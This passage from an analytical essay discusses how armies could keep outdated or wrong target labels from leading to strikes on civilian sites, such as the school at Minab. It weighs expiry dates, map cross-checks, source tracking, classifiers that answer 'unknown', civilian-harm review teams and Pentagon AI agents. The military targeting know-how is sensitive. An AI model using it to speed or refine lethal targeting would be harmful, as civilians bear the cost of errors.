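Setting the same time limit for every record would make little sense, because some records go out of date much faster than others. Suppose, using invented rates, that an army accepts 1 per cent of labels being wrong by the time they expire. If 0.1 per cent of missile silos change use each year, a label for a silo can last ten years. If 2 per cent of buildings at the edges of bases change use each year, their labels should expire after six months. If 5 per cent of phones change hands each month, a record linking a man to a phone should expire after about six days.

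Regularly rechecking building records can be manageable. An army with 20,000 records that checked each one every two years would make 10,000 checks a year. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one analyst, though difficult sites would take much longer. Finding the analyst may be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

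A hard stop can fail if staff renew a record without looking at the site, or if correcting the spelling of a name resets the date. The date should be that of the latest evidence of how the building is used. An expired no-strike entry, however, should still protect the site until someone shows that the protection no longer applies.

Commanders will also want a way to override the hard stop. That is reasonable for a mobile launcher that may leave in ten minutes, but much harder to justify for a building they have had on file for a decade. The software could allow an override only if a senior officer signs it and gives a reason for that particular target. If officers start signing overrides for whole lists, they will be able to bypass the hard stop as easily as a warning.

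Making vetting compulsory would have a similar effect. US doctrine leaves it optional, although a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg, in an account published by the Los Angeles Times, that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

### Comparison with public maps, registers and recent images

Some targeting experts hope that an automatic check against public websites such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to review. The software would list every mapped place inside a target's boundary and compare the place types with the function code in the target record. If a target recorded as a "naval facility" were mapped as a school, the software would send the record to an analyst with the newest available image.

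Checking the target against public maps or business listings would very probably have raised an alert at Minab. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the school was marked on Google Maps. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing Reuters, notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. The same check would flag a record that listed Tehran's Police Park as a police station, or a geocoded point that had landed on a clinic.

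Most alerts would be false. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes ten civilian sites, and the check catches seven of them. If it also flags 10 per cent of the 990 military sites, perhaps because there is a café next to the fence, it will raise 106 alerts, only seven of them correct. At 15 minutes each, an analyst would need about 26 hours to review them all. Identifying seven civilian buildings is well worth that time, but analysts who find that 93 per cent of alerts are false may start dismissing them without looking.

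The three civilian sites that the check missed show that maps are incomplete. Official school registers can fill some gaps, but governments sometimes record the wrong coordinates, and an army may not be able to get the register once a war has begun. Recent images help with unmapped sites, although software that detects schools in them is far less reliable in places missing from its training data. The absence of an alert should never count as proof that a building is military.

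Map entries can also be false. Volunteers edit some maps, so an enemy could label a missile store as a school. An analyst should therefore investigate any conflict between the map and the record before a decision is made. The map is still useful because the analyst can check its label against evidence that is much harder to fake, such as a playground, a website and years of enrolment records.

### Looking for evidence against a target

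Comparing maps checks for one kind of conflict. An analyst can search more broadly by assuming the label is wrong and asking what they would then expect to find. For a suspected naval building, that might be a separate gate, children's timetables online or a note in another database that no one acted on.

One good piece of contrary evidence can greatly increase the probability that a label is wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a building labelled as naval is really a school. Suppose also that play markings are visible from above at 60 per cent of schools but only 1 per cent of naval buildings, making them 60 times more common at schools. If the analyst finds play markings, the odds that the building is a school rise from 1:99 to 60:99. That is a probability of 38 per cent, high enough that no commander should strike the building without checking it again.

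The search works badly if the people who proposed the target also run it, because they already have an explanation for whatever they find. In May 2023, a US drone strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a shepherd whom the military at first took for an al-Qaeda leader. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren, senators wrote that the public timeline suggested the Pentagon might still suffer from "deadly confirmation bias" and resist outside information. Central Command acknowledged that Masto was a civilian a year after the strike. The Pentagon had released its plan for reducing civilian harm about eight months before the strike, but the plan did not prevent his death.

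Palantir has reportedly added a search of this kind to Maven since the Minab strike. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose investigation appeared in the Los Angeles Times, that the new functions "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". They also flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the work had already caught some anomalies.

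That account comes from one anonymous source, who didn't say how many of the anomalies were wrong labels or how many wrong labels the functions missed. It is also unclear which databases the functions can search. If they read only the file in Maven, they would have missed the 2019 analyst's remark about Minab, which was in a separate tool. An old image date or a conflict with a newer image might still have been enough to cast doubt on the label.

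The Pentagon could test the functions without waiting for another mistake. Staff could plant 100 records with known errors in a training list and count how many the software flags, along with how many good records it flags by mistake. Nobody has published such a test, though one may exist.

### Recording where each cue came from

Ten copies of one observation can look like ten confirmations. In principle, the remedy is fairly simple. Each entry in a target file would list the original observation's identifier, date and method, and software would count all entries from the same observation as one.

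For the clinic on the invented naval base, the file might contain a function code, a briefing slide, a list of buildings inside the old fence and a summary by a language model. All four come from one analyst who traced the fence in 2013. An officer who saw "4 entries, 1 source, 2013" would find the label less convincing than one who saw four documents in agreement. In Belgrade, the same rule would have shown reviewers that several databases had copied the embassy's address from one another, and that the procurement office's coordinates came from lines drawn on a map, which nobody had told them.

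Old records are the main difficulty, because analysts may no longer be able to work out where many of the labels in MIDB came from. The software should mark such entries as having an unknown source and not treat them as independent. Analysts in a hurry may also leave the source field at its default, and some agencies will hide a source to protect it. A hidden source can still have an identifier that shows whether two reports share it.

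The revised US doctrine calls for the whole targeting system to share standardised data and stop relying on local databases. At Minab, sharing data this way could have brought the 2019 remark to the people who needed it. But it can also spread a wrong label to more files, as happened with the embassy's old address. Sharing is safer if each item is copied along with its source.

### Software that can answer "unknown"

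A classifier that has only the categories "school", "clinic" and "barracks" will put a bakery in one of them. Developers can instead have it return "unknown" whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This catches doubtful names, uncertain phone matches and ambiguous images, but only if the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right.

Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that an Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence, according to the Air Force Times. "It was confidently wrong," he said, and blamed the training data. If such a program had been set to answer "unknown" whenever its confidence fell below 80 per cent, it would hardly ever have done so. The example is several years old and newer models may do better, but the problem can return whenever the images come from a new sensor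 or country.

A safer method is to test the program on local sites whose use people have already checked. For each new building, the program then lists every category it can't rule out at a chosen error rate. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the list should include the true category for about 95 of 100 buildings like those in the test. If the list contains both "school" and "barracks", the answer is "unknown". The error rate is an average over all buildings, so the list could miss the true category much more often for schools, and the guarantee no longer holds if the new buildings differ from the tested ones.

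The rest of the process must also allow "unknown" as an answer. An analyst who exports "unknown" to the function-code field of a US target record may still have to pick a category. Quotas also push analysts to pick one, because a site of unknown use can't count toward a list of 1,000 targets. Marking a site "unknown" is useful only if the site stays off the strike list until a person has found out more.

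Abstaining does nothing for a label that everyone believes. A database query that returns the naval code for Minab has no doubt to report.

### Review by a civilian-harm team

Civilian-harm teams help mainly because they start by looking for civilians. A targeting analyst reviewing a naval facility has reason to look for sailors, but a colleague mapping the area's schools may find a school at the target itself.

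Such a team can still miss a wrong label if it accepts the target and studies only its surroundings. Civilian-harm specialists who help develop targets can question a label before anyone has approved it, but those who join during mission planning may be asked only about the size of the bomb. The Office of Senator Luján (2026) published a letter accusing Defense Secretary Hegseth of removing these specialists from the teams that develop targets.

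The capacity for this work has also shrunk outside Central Command. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023 to provide training and expertise, had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon also abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm, which might have shown reviewers where similar mistakes had happened. Crow and Warren, two Democratic lawmakers, wrote that the Army had stopped paying for the data platform and for training.

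The Pentagon's inspector general examined the programme in *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2026). ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The evaluation described civilian-protection work as largely "inactive" and found that the cuts had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately or track harm to them, The Intercept reports. The Straits Times reported that Central Command hosted a symposium on civilian harm in October 2026, and that its spokesman said the event reflected a focus on improving such work.

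More staff might not have been enough either. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. If commanders can skip a team's review, it protects nobody when they are most rushed. Requiring the team's approval for fixed targets in populated areas would fix that, but the team would need enough staff to examine each target properly.

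The remaining staff have tried to make up some of the difference with software. They helped to develop a Maven tool that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment, and a prototype AI assistant that cut civilian assessment time by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. The Intercept gives no figure for accuracy, so it's unclear whether the faster assessments found as many schools as the slower ones.

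*How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, a Just Security essay by a former member of the centre's staff, says the Pentagon has no programme for AI that reduces civilian harm, despite a budget of more than $13 billion for AI in 2026. Given these tools, there evidently was some such work, but it was small. The essay also proposes "dynamic" no-strike lists that software would keep up to date. These could have added the al-Jinah mosque once people started praying there, if somebody had collected the data. The essay argues that armies know far more about their enemies than about the civilians around them, and no program can list a school that appears in none of its sources.

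### Agent Network and the proposals in Congress

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). That month, Bloomberg described the automatic check against Google Maps and then immediately mentioned an effort "along these lines". The Decoder wrote that the Pentagon had moved in exactly that direction.

On present evidence, however, the network's stated purpose is to give commanders options faster. In a press release quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the Pentagon says the agents will "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into "clearly presented options". It adds that the network does not select or strike targets by itself. The quoted passages don't mention checking labels, public maps or outdated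 records, though an agent that reads many systems might well come across a remark like the one from 2019.

It is also uncertain how reliably an AI agent can check records against maps. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a short piece of text), so it can't reliably solve a problem that needs more. This limit matters less here, because comparing a record with a map takes little computation and an agent can use an ordinary program to do it. Governing the agents seems to be a more serious problem. An intelligence security official told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to use agents, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. If an agent copied a wrong label into several files, people would need a log to trace the error.

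Congress has concentrated on who gives the order. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. This could prevent a machine from launching an attack by itself, but people already had the final decision at Minab. A rule requiring them to see the label's date and source would address the error there more directly.

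Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed efforts to regulate military AI but found important gaps remaining in the protection of civilians. The provisions to force the release of the Minab report could help fill those gaps, since the findings would show which checks staff skipped. In early December the bill was in final negotiations, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Negotiators could still remove any of these provisions.

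### Would more AI reduce the errors or multiply them?

Supporters of more AI can point out that people had years to correct the Minab record and didn't. Software can compare a thousand targets with a map in minutes, and its performance doesn't decline with repetition. On this view, the military erred by automating the listing and striking of targets before the checking.

Defense One argued in March 2026 that the Minab strike indicated Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. Semafor's account partly weakens this argument, because it describes AI as mostly a tool for finding unknown or moving targets, and Minab was a fixed site that people had identified long before. But software can still increase the number of fixed targets a small staff prepares in a day, and each additional target could be mislabeled.

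Both effects fit into one line:

civilian sites struck by mistake = targets × share of labels that are wrong × share of wrong labels that the checks miss

Suppose an army has 100 targets, 2 per cent of them are wrongly labelled, and its checks miss half of the wrong labels. It then strikes one civilian site by mistake. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000 and nothing else changes, it strikes ten. To get back to one, the checks would have to catch 95 per cent of the wrong labels. An army that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut the share of wrong labels it misses to a tenth to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same, and cut it further if the additional targets rest on weaker evidence.

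The critics therefore have the better argument about software that produces more targets, while the supporters have the better argument about software that checks them. An army can adopt the checks without speeding up its targeting. The most useful checks don't need advanced AI. A hard stop compares two dates, and the check that could have saved the Kunduz hospital compares two sets of coordinates. Language models could help find evidence in free text, such as a remark about a new wall, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published figures showing that the models do this reliably.

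The table gives a rough judgement of how much each safeguard, if staff use it, could help against errors from each kind of evidence. No public test has compared the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Names | People | Location | Old records | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-strike list and notified coordinates | Some | Little | Much | Some | Some |
| Expiry date with a hard stop | Little | Much | Some | Much | Some |
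| Public maps, registers and recent images | Much | Little | Much | Much | Some |
| Search for disqualifying evidence | Much | Much | Some | Much | Some |
| Source recorded for each cue | Much | Some | Much | Some | Some |
| Answer of "unknown" | Some | Some | Some | Little | Much |
| Civilian-harm team | Some | Some | Much | Some | Some |
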